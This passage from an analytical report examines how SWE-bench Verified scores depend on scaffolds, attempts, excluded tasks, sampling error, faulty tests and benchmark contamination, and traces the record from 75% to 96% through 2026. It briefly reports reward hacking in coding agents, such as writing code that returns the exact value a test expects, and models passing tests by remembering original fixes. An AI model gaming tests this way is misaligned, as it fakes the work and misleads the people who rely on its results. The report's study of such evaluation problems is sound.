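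Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, gave scaffolds more credit, judging that they determine a score as much as the model's ability does. Later evidence supports this view. When Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, software environments and token limits for its own tests in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. A poor setup can still hide what a model can do. But better setups do not explain the records of 2024 and 2025, because Anthropic got its 49% with a simpler scaffold than many of those it beat.

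Better training is therefore the most likely main cause of the rise, but it is much harder to say which part of the training mattered. Anthropic describes its training data only as a proprietary mix of public, purchased and internally generated material. It says it tuned Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests and more for practical work. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 on real-world coding tasks. Neither company has published how many repository tasks it used, how it rewarded the models, or what the score would have been without that training. Some of the gain may have come from better general training earlier on, or from training the models to imitate skilled programmers.

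The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet contains a clue that tests played a part in the rewards. It has a chapter called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", and its summary lists reward hacking among the problems Anthropic studied in agents. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended work, for example by writing code that returns the exact value a test expects. A model rewarded for passing tests during training would be likely to pick up this habit.

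## Test settings that move a score

The companies that reported the scores of 2024 and 2025 also chose how to run the tests, and they chose differently. As a result, one model can have several correct scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has at least six on SWE-bench Verified:

| Score | Test settings |
|---|---|
| 52.8% | mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell |
| 58.2% | SWE-agent |
| 60.6% | OpenHands |
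| 62.3% | Anthropic's scaffold, one attempt per task |
| 63.7% | Anthropic's scaffold, one attempt, 11 tasks left out |
| 70.3% | Anthropic's setup with several attempts per task |

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, gives the lowest score, and the 60.6% comes from All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands. The highest and lowest scores are 17.5 points apart, while GPT-5's published score is only 12.6 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3%.

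### One attempt or several

For a single-attempt score, the system writes one patch per task and submits it. For a parallel-attempt score, it writes several patches independently and picks one to submit. Anthropic reported both kinds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and advertised the higher figure on *The best AI for developers*.

Extra attempts probably added a little less than the eight points between 62.3% and 70.3%. Anthropic could run only 489 of the 500 tasks. A score of 63.7% on those is about 311 solved tasks, which is 62.3% of 500, so Anthropic seems to have counted the 11 missing tasks as failures to get 62.3%. If the 70.3% is a share of the 489, as seems likely, it should be compared with 63.7%, and the gain is 6.6 points.

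Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, scored 77.2% with a single attempt and 82.0% with parallel attempts, according to Anthropic figures that the coding-tool company Verdent lists. For both models, the extra attempts solved roughly a fifth of the tasks that a single attempt did not.

The system has to pick its patch without seeing the hidden tests. Developers have found several ways to do this:

- The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had a model write ten patches per task, each with its own test. The system kept the three patches that passed the most of these tests, and the model then chose among them.
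- All Hands AI ran OpenHands several times on each task and discarded patches that failed the project's existing tests or a test that reproduced the bug. A separately trained "critic" model then judged which of the remaining patches was most likely to be right.
- ByteDance, the company behind Trae, had three models from different companies write patches, filtered them with existing tests, and left the final choice to a selector agent.

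More attempts help only on tasks that the model solves some of the time. If it solves a task with probability $x$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-x)^k$. Five attempts raise a 50% chance to 97%.

Agents solve many tasks in some runs but not in others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models ten times each on all 500 tasks, in several configurations. With a small scaffold, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. Yang and colleagues had earlier found a larger relative gap between the average and at-least-once scores for SWE-agent with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite. It solved 17.9% in an average run and 32.7% at least once in six.

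The 76.2% and 32.7% are upper limits for a system that always picks a correct patch when it has one. They are not valid parallel-attempt scores, because identifying the correct patches required the hidden tests.

### Tasks left out

A tester may leave out tasks that won't run on its computers, for example because the tests need internet access or two pieces of required software conflict. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484. The scores in later Anthropic releases cover all 500.

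If a system scores $s$ on $n$ of the 500 tasks, its score on the full set must lie between

$$\frac{sn}{500}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{sn+(500-n)}{500}$$

GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks, which means it solved about 357. Its score on the full set would be between 71.5%, if it failed every missing task, and 76%, if it solved them all.

Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies inside that range. GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks to stay ahead on the full set. At its success rate on the other tasks, it would have solved about 17, so its lead depends on one or two tasks that OpenAI never ran.

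The true effect is probably well below these limits, since tasks that are hard to install aren't necessarily hard to fix. When Epoch AI dropped its 16 excluded tasks from GPT-5 mini's results on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard, the score changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. For 11 of the 16, at least one run on that leaderboard had produced a correct patch.

### Scaffolds and budgets

The scaffold has moved scores more than the missing tasks have. On Verified, switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15, according to Epoch AI. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared leaderboard entries that use the same model:

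| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% |
| SWE-agent | 62.4% | 69.0% |
| Shell and editing tools | 63.2% | 72.4% |
| OpenHands | 66.4% | 70.4% |

The gains over mini-SWE-agent are smaller for the stronger model, and the OpenHands gain is probably overstated. OpenHands' 66.4% is well above All Hands AI's ordinary score of 60.6% with the same model, so it likely reflects several attempts with a critic choosing among them. If so, the scaffold accounts for about eight points of the gain and the extra attempts for the other six.

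Epoch AI's procedure shows how many choices go into a scaffold. The model takes one action at a time, using a shell, a text editor and a tool that applies patches. After each turn, the scaffold shows it how many tokens it has left. The limit is 2 million tokens of new text, plus 20 million that the model rereads from earlier in the run. A model that goes over must submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI also cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history so the model can't look up the human fix.

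Epoch AI changed its tools, software environments and token limits together in its February 2026 upgrade, so nobody can attribute the rise in scores to any one of them. After the upgrade, GPT-5.1 still scored only 68% in Epoch AI's test, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold, but missing tasks or a different reasoning setting could explain part of it.

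Vals AI keeps its procedure simpler. It runs all 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and leaves the model's settings at the provider's defaults, except that it raises the token limit as far as it will go. The SWE-bench team also runs a leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent, so the two should agree closely. Tabbit lists most of the team's scores in the table below, and the one for GPT-5 mini comes from Epoch AI:

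| Model | SWE-bench team | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning at SWE-bench | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 72.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.9% | 60.8% |

The two testers' scores differ by 0.4 to 3 points, and neither tester's are consistently higher. Gaps this size can reverse a close ranking. When the SWE-bench team updated its leaderboard in February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was about a point ahead of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. At Vals AI, Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 1.8 points.

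Shell-only scores used to be several points below those the developers reported. Vals AI measured 69.0% for GPT-5 and 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about six points below OpenAI's figure and about seven below Anthropic's. By 2026 the gap had closed for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% at Vals AI, one point above Anthropic's figure.

In some of Vals AI's tests, models scored lower in commercial scaffolds than in the plain shell. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The scores may have been lower because the products stopped sooner, as the models worked for much less time in them. An average task took Claude Opus 4.8 over nine minutes and cost $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent, compared with about two minutes and $0.67 in Claude Code.

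Results from other benchmarks are mixed on how much the scaffold matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports testing three recent open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 harder tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, and the choice of scaffold only 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Scaffolds affect scores less than they did in 2024, though switching to a new one can still change the score.

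Hardware has a smaller effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied the memory available on 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. The programming interface a tester uses to connect to the model can matter too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on Verified from using its newer interface.

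### A changed prompt

Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its usual prompt and 81.42% with a modified one. The difference is about three tasks.

Even a change this small can determine whether a chart shows a gain or a loss. Keenable's timeline of Anthropic's scores uses the 81.42%, a gain of 0.52 points over Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. With the usual prompt, the newer model scored 0.1 points lower than Opus 4.5.

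### Sampling error

A score would also move if the benchmark contained a different 500 tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool and calculating the resulting error.

Count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0. If a system solves a share $p$ of the pool, the result on a random task has mean $p$ and variance

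$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

For $n$ independent tasks, the variances add up to $np(1-p)$. The score is the total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. With 500 tasks, this margin is 3.5 points at a score of 80% and 1.9 points at 95%. The margin for Python projects in general is probably wider, because so many of the tasks come from Django that they are not really independent.

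Running the same 500 tasks again removes only part of this error. The variance has two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{n}+\frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{nK}$$

Here $x$ is the system's chance of solving a given task and $K$ is the number of runs. The first term comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark and doesn't change with more runs. The second comes from luck within each run and shrinks as $K$ grows.

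For Devstral-2, at a score of 63.5%, the formula for a single run gives a standard error of 2.15 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Removing all the variation between runs would lower the standard error only to about 1.85 points, since $\sqrt{2.15^2-1.1^2}\approx1.85$.

Chance differences between identical runs are still large enough to mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration they tested ten times, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token, did not prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a choice. In one Django task, two temperature-zero runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one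 searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task.

Choosing the better of two results also inflates a score. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic published the higher of its scores with and without extended thinking. Single runs in these experiments typically varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, if two settings are equally good and each is run once, the higher score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Averaging several runs per setting reduces this bias.

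Comparing two systems is easier when both have attempted the same tasks. If each scored about 80% on its own random set of 500, the 95% margin on the difference would be 5.0 points. On a shared set, a run of unusually hard tasks hurts both systems, and the tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If system A solves $b$ tasks that B fails, and B solves $c$ tasks that A fails, the standard error of the difference is

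$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that A solves 45 tasks that B fails and B solves 35 that A fails. A leads by two points. Because both systems ran the same tasks, the margin of error on that lead is 3.5 points instead of 5.0, but the lead could still be chance. These numbers are realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of systems on Verified and found that the error of the difference between two scores is usually about the same as the error of one score.

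Repeated runs help much more when models are compared on the same tasks, because sharing tasks already removes most of the error that repetition can't reduce. Wang compared two versions of a model in training, both started from the same point. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) raised it to 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

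Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, a tester needs nine runs of each system to reliably detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Anthropic advises doubting any lead under three points unless the test settings are known to match.

### What a comparable score has to state

Two scores on SWE-bench Verified are comparable only if a reader can check that these settings match:

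- **Tasks:** how many the tester ran, which ones it left out, and whether it counted those as failures.
- **Attempts:** how many patches the system wrote per task and how it chose one.
- **Scaffold:** its name and version, the tools it offers and any change to the prompt.
- **Model settings:** the exact version of the model and how much reasoning the tester allowed.
- **Limits:** the maximum tokens, time and cost per task, the memory available, and whether the model could use the internet or see the project's later history.
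- **Runs:** how many the tester averaged and how much they varied.

A tester should also publish the result for each task, so that anyone can recalculate two systems' scores on the tasks that both attempted and work out the error of the difference between those scores.

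## From 75% to 95%

GPT-5 held the record on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025 with 74.9%. Less than a year later, the record was 96.0%. It rose unevenly, gaining six points by late November, staying flat for more than four months, and then jumping 13 points with a single model in April 2026.

These are the scores that developers reported:

| Date | Model | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
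| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% |
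| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% |

The November scores come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic. The score for Claude Opus 4.7 and the exact dates for February and April come from There's An AI For That, a website that collects developers' scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and the two June models.

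### Four months at 81%

Claude Opus 4.5 set its record five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for coding. The next few flagship models did not beat it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, but in February the company still reported 80.9% as the best score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both came within two tasks of the record, a gap much smaller than the random variation in a single run's score.

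The developers' own scaffolds did not cause the plateau. Vals AI, which gives every model the same plain shell, measured 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 76.4% and 78.8% for Google's two models. The best models from different companies all stopped at nearly the same score, so the test itself may have limited them.

The months before the plateau were less slow than they look. Each point is harder to gain when fewer unsolved tasks remain, so it helps to look at the share of tasks that the best model fails. If that share falls from $f_0$ to $f_1$ in $t$ months at a steady rate, the time it takes to halve is

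$$h=\frac{t\,\ln 2}{\ln(f_0/f_1)}$$

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the failure rate fell from about 60% to 25.1%, a halving time of 9.5 months. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 25.1% to 19.1% in about 3.6 months, a halving time of 9.1 months. By this measure, progress continued at about the same pace until late November 2025 and then stopped.

If the failure rate had kept halving every nine months, the best score in mid-April 2026 would have been about 87%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% that week. This projection is only a rough guide, since failures need not shrink at a constant rate, but it suggests that Opus 4.7 was back on trend after the pause and that Mythos Preview was well above it.

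### OpenAI stops reporting the score

On 23 February 2026, during the plateau, OpenAI announced that it no longer reported Verified scores, and it asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) starts from the slowdown and examines whether the remaining failures come from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI mostly blamed the tasks. Its reviewers had found serious faults in most of the 138 hard tasks they checked, and its tests for memorization suggested that every model it probed had seen some of the problems or fixes in training. The second finding is worse for the benchmark. Faulty tests that no model can pass lower the maximum score, but models below that maximum can still be ranked. If a model can pass a faulty test by remembering the original fix, a higher score may just mean that it saw more of the benchmark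 in training. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement while it worked on new tests that would stay out of training data. It gave up little by dropping Verified, since Anthropic held the record, but that was probably not its only reason. OpenAI had paid for the human review that created Verified, and the first case of contamination it described was in its own GPT-5.2.

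Since then, only outsiders have published scores for OpenAI's new models. Anthropic's comparison table from June 2026 lists no Verified score for GPT-5.5. Vals AI measured 82.6% for that model and 96.2% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's models kept improving on the benchmark after the company dropped it.

### The jump to 93.9%

About six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% two months earlier. The new model solved about 65 more tasks, cutting failures by two thirds, so the plateau near 81% was not a hard limit.

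Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. It gave the model instead to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software. The best score for a publicly available model was 87.6% in April, 88.6% in May, and 95.0% in June, with Claude Fable 5.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that look for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When one triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this is why Fable 5 scores slightly lower than Mythos 5 on certain benchmarks. On Verified the gap is half a point, or two to three tasks per run, which could also be due to chance even though both scores are averages of five runs.

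### What Anthropic has disclosed about Mythos

In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, Anthropic calls Mythos its most capable class of models for cybersecurity and biology research, and says it developed the Fable models to offer similar abilities more widely. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, but judged the model well below the company's own engineers at AI research and development.

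Anthropic's published description of how it trained Mythos 5 does not explain the jump. The company says it used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It describes the data for Claude Opus 5, which is not in the Mythos class, in almost the same words. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

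Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5 system card that, as training went on, the model thought about being graded more often while working on coding tasks. Graded coding tasks were therefore part of its training, as they probably were for earlier Claude models, but Anthropic does not say how many there were or whether the Mythos models got more of them than earlier models did.

The other clue that Fable 5 may be a larger model is its price, though companies set prices for many reasons. At launch it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. If size did help Anthropic reach 95%, it soon stopped being necessary. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% six weeks after Fable 5 came out. In Vals AI's tests, an average task cost $1.29 with Opus 5 and $2.05 with Fable 5.

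Longer runs do not explain the jump either. In Vals AI's runs, Fable 5 used about 720,000 tokens per task, less than half as many as Claude Opus 4.8, and solved 32 more tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and solved 68 more. The lower token counts could mean that these models find bugs faster or that they remember where the fixes go, since either would reduce the number of steps.

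### Which tasks the newer models solved

Vals AI breaks down its results by how long OpenAI's reviewers thought a developer would need for each task. Its counts for the two shortest time bands differ by two tasks from those Epoch AI used.

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) | Over 4 h (3) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% | 69.0% |
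| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 75% | 43% | 33% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 79% | 64% | 67% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 97.0% |

Scores rose first on the long tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, and ten of those came from the 45 tasks that reviewers thought would take over an hour. The two models did about equally well on the shortest tasks.

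Most of the later gains came from medium-length tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 103 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5. The rounded percentages imply that about 20 of these were in the shortest band, 59 in the second and 24 in the two longest. The second band contributed most because it had the most failures left. Opus 5 had 83% to 89% fewer failures than Opus 4.5 in each of the first three bands, and it solved all three tasks in the longest band. The jump from 40% to 90% on tasks of one to four hours looks larger than the others mainly because Opus 4.5 had failed so many of them.

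By the summer of 2026, reviewers' estimates of how long a fix would take a developer no longer predicted which tasks the best models would fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour. Its 18 failures were all on shorter tasks, including five or six that reviewers thought a developer could fix in under 15 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one long task and 18 shorter ones. These results suggest that the remaining failures have little to do with the amount of work in a fix, and unfair tests are an obvious alternative explanation. There are too few long tasks to conclude that they have become easier than the short ones.

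The scores also depend on who ran the test. Anthropic's figures show a gain of only one point from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, while Vals AI measured a gain of 6.6 points. The two agree on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but Anthropic's score for Opus 4.7 is 5.6 points higher. Anthropic runs its models at the highest available reasoning effort, while Vals AI uses the provider's default, and Opus 4.7 may have benefited more from the extra effort than its successors did.

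### Other developers reach 93%

Anthropic was the first to pass 90%, but it did not stay alone for long. By 1 September 2026, when Vals AI last updated its leaderboard, five other developers had a model above 93%:

| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 77.4% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% |
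| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 71.4% | Grok 4.6 | 95.6% |
| Zhipu AI | GLM 5.1 | 76.4% | GLM 5.3 | 95.4% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 Code | 78.2% | Kimi K3 | 93.4% |

Google is missing because its best score at Vals AI was 80.8%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, so this score is weak evidence of what its largest models could do by then.

Some of the new high scores came from very cheap models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a lower-priced relative of Sol, solved 93.0% of the tasks at four cents per task, while GPT-5 had solved 69.0% at 27 cents per task. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, whose name indicates 27 billion parameters, scored 86.0%, almost ten points more than Claude Opus 4.5 in the same test.

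If Anthropic had found a special method for Mythos, other companies either found it too or matched the result without it within a few months. The leaderboard alone can't distinguish between two possible causes, general improvements in training and shared training data. Training improvements could have spread that fast because all these companies were working on coding agents. Shared data could have had the same effect because the benchmark's issues and fixes are public and every developer collects code from GitHub.

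### The open-weight record

Open-weight models stayed close behind throughout this period. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model scored 80.2%, averaged over four runs, according to There's An AI For That. That was 0.7 points below the record Claude Opus 4.5 had set less than three months earlier.

Independent tests showed MiniMax further behind. Vals AI measured 74.2% for M2.5, six points below MiniMax's figure and 2.2 points below Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold. The difference between the developer's figure and Vals AI's was larger for Qwen 3.7 Max, for which Alibaba reported 80.4% in May and Vals AI measured 68.8%. A scaffold built for the model could explain part of such differences, but the differences still make developers' figures a poor basis for measuring a lag of a few months.

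DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, at 96.4%, is the best candidate for the open-weight record on the Vals AI leaderboard. The leaderboard does not mark which models are open-weight, but DeepSeek has usually published the weights of its main models, as have the companies behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Vals AI still describes a clear trend for closed models to score higher. That was true of earlier results, but these three companies now hold four of the top ten places.

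The DeepSeek model appears to date from 13 August, judging by the number in its name. If so, it passed Fable 5's 95.0% about two months after Fable 5 came out, at a twentieth of the cost per task. Two months probably understates how far behind open-weight models were in general, because leaders at 95% have almost no room to pull ahead, and any model that gets close seems to have caught up.

### The last scores

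Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) reports a score of 96.0%, which appears to be the highest from a laboratory. The score is an average of five runs, and its half-point lead over Mythos 5 does not show that Opus 5 is better. Opus 5 also tops the Vals AI leaderboard, with 97.0%.

Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, although its record score on Verified was a point higher. It also left Verified out of the summary table at the start of the results, where the benchmark had been the second row in June, and mentioned the score only in a list further down. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic promoted the model with other coding benchmarks. On one of them, FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% and Opus 5 scored 43.3%. The two models are only 7.4 points apart on Verified.

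Vals AI has archived its results for the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it, citing saturation. Anthropic's later announcements also feature other tests. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) leads with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the model, released on 28 September, scored 70.6%, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5. In November Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on more than a dozen benchmarks, none of them a version of SWE-bench. The best score on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the two coding tests used instead, was 49.1%.

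## Tests that reject right patches and accept wrong ones

Tests can make two kinds of mistake. Accepting a wrong patch raises a system's score, and rejecting a right one lowers it. If $s$ is the reported score, $a$ the share of tasks on which the tests accept a wrong patch, and $r$ the share on which they reject a right one, the share of issues the system really fixed is

$$s-a+r$$

Both errors occur on SWE-bench Verified. $r$ matters most for explaining the plateau near 81%, and $a$ for judging the scores above 90%.

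### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

When OpenAI gave up on Verified in February 2026, its main evidence of faulty tests came from 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Converted to whole tasks, the results are:

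| Result | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

One of the narrow tests belongs to task 4551 from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String` for a variable marked as text.

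The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the test file imports that function by name. If a patch draws the right diagram but has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before any test in the file runs. SWE-bench's creators had tried to filter out tasks like this one, but neither they nor the 2024 reviewers removed it.

SymPy task 18199 has tests that are too wide. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function looks for numbers $x$ that satisfy

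$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The issue says that the function misses the root $x=0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0 as a root, because $0^5$ and 289 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

A small patch can add the missing root, but the original pull request also closed two other issues and made the function work when $p$ is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the AI system is given the text of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

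The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the rate for the whole benchmark would require a representative sample. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. Some of the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit could also have narrow tests, if o3 usually happened to write what those tests require.

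### Epoch AI's lower estimate

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved raises the estimate to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites this range.

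The two estimates differ mainly because the reviewers judged tasks differently. If OpenAI's engineers had rejected 35% of their 138 tasks, they would have found about 48 faulty ones, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's range.

Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. They counted one task as invalid because the issue reported a problem with negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes, though a careful programmer might well have handled both. OpenAI's reviewers either applied an even stricter standard or found problems that Brand and Denain would have missed.

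### The ceiling at 83.6%

If no system could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be

$$\frac{500-82}{500}=83.6\%$$

The record had stopped at 80.9% in November 2025, just below this ceiling, so faulty tests looked like a good explanation for the plateau.

Even then, a system could exceed this ceiling. To score 80.9% without passing any of the 82 tasks, a system would have to solve about 97% of the other 418. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible.

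Later models scored far above the ceiling. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, an average of 22.5 failures per run. Even if every failure was on one of the 82 faulty tasks, the model must have passed at least 59 of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's test, or 15 failures, so it must have passed at least 67. Both scores are also above the 90% to 95% ceiling that Epoch AI's estimate implies.

There are three likely reasons why models pass tests that reviewers considered unfair:

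- They may guess what the tests require from the surrounding code. The Pylint test imports `get_annotation` together with `get_visibility`, which has the same kind of name, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating such a function. A thorough model might also extend `nthroot_mod` further than the issue asks.
- They may remember the original fix from their training data.
- The reviewers may have been too severe, and some of the tests may be fair.

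A later audit gives a rough idea of how much reviewers' severity could explain. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the same 286 suspect tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In one, engineers judged 249 of them broken. In the other, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. The agents could run the code and check whether the project's conventions settled an ambiguity.

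If the engineers who reviewed Verified were too strict by the same proportion, about 16 of the 82 tasks would be fair. Mythos 5 passed 59, so many of the other passes probably came from guessing or memory. OpenAI instead interpreted the gap as a sign that the agents had missed some faults, in which case even more of the passes would need explaining.

### Passing patches read by hand

To find patches that passed when they should have failed, researchers have to check the successes. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, did this for SWE-agent with GPT-4, which had resolved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench. Three of them independently compared 251 of its successful patches with the human fixes:

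| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Wrong fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changes to different files or functions from the human fix | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, but different from the human fix | 76 | 30.3% |
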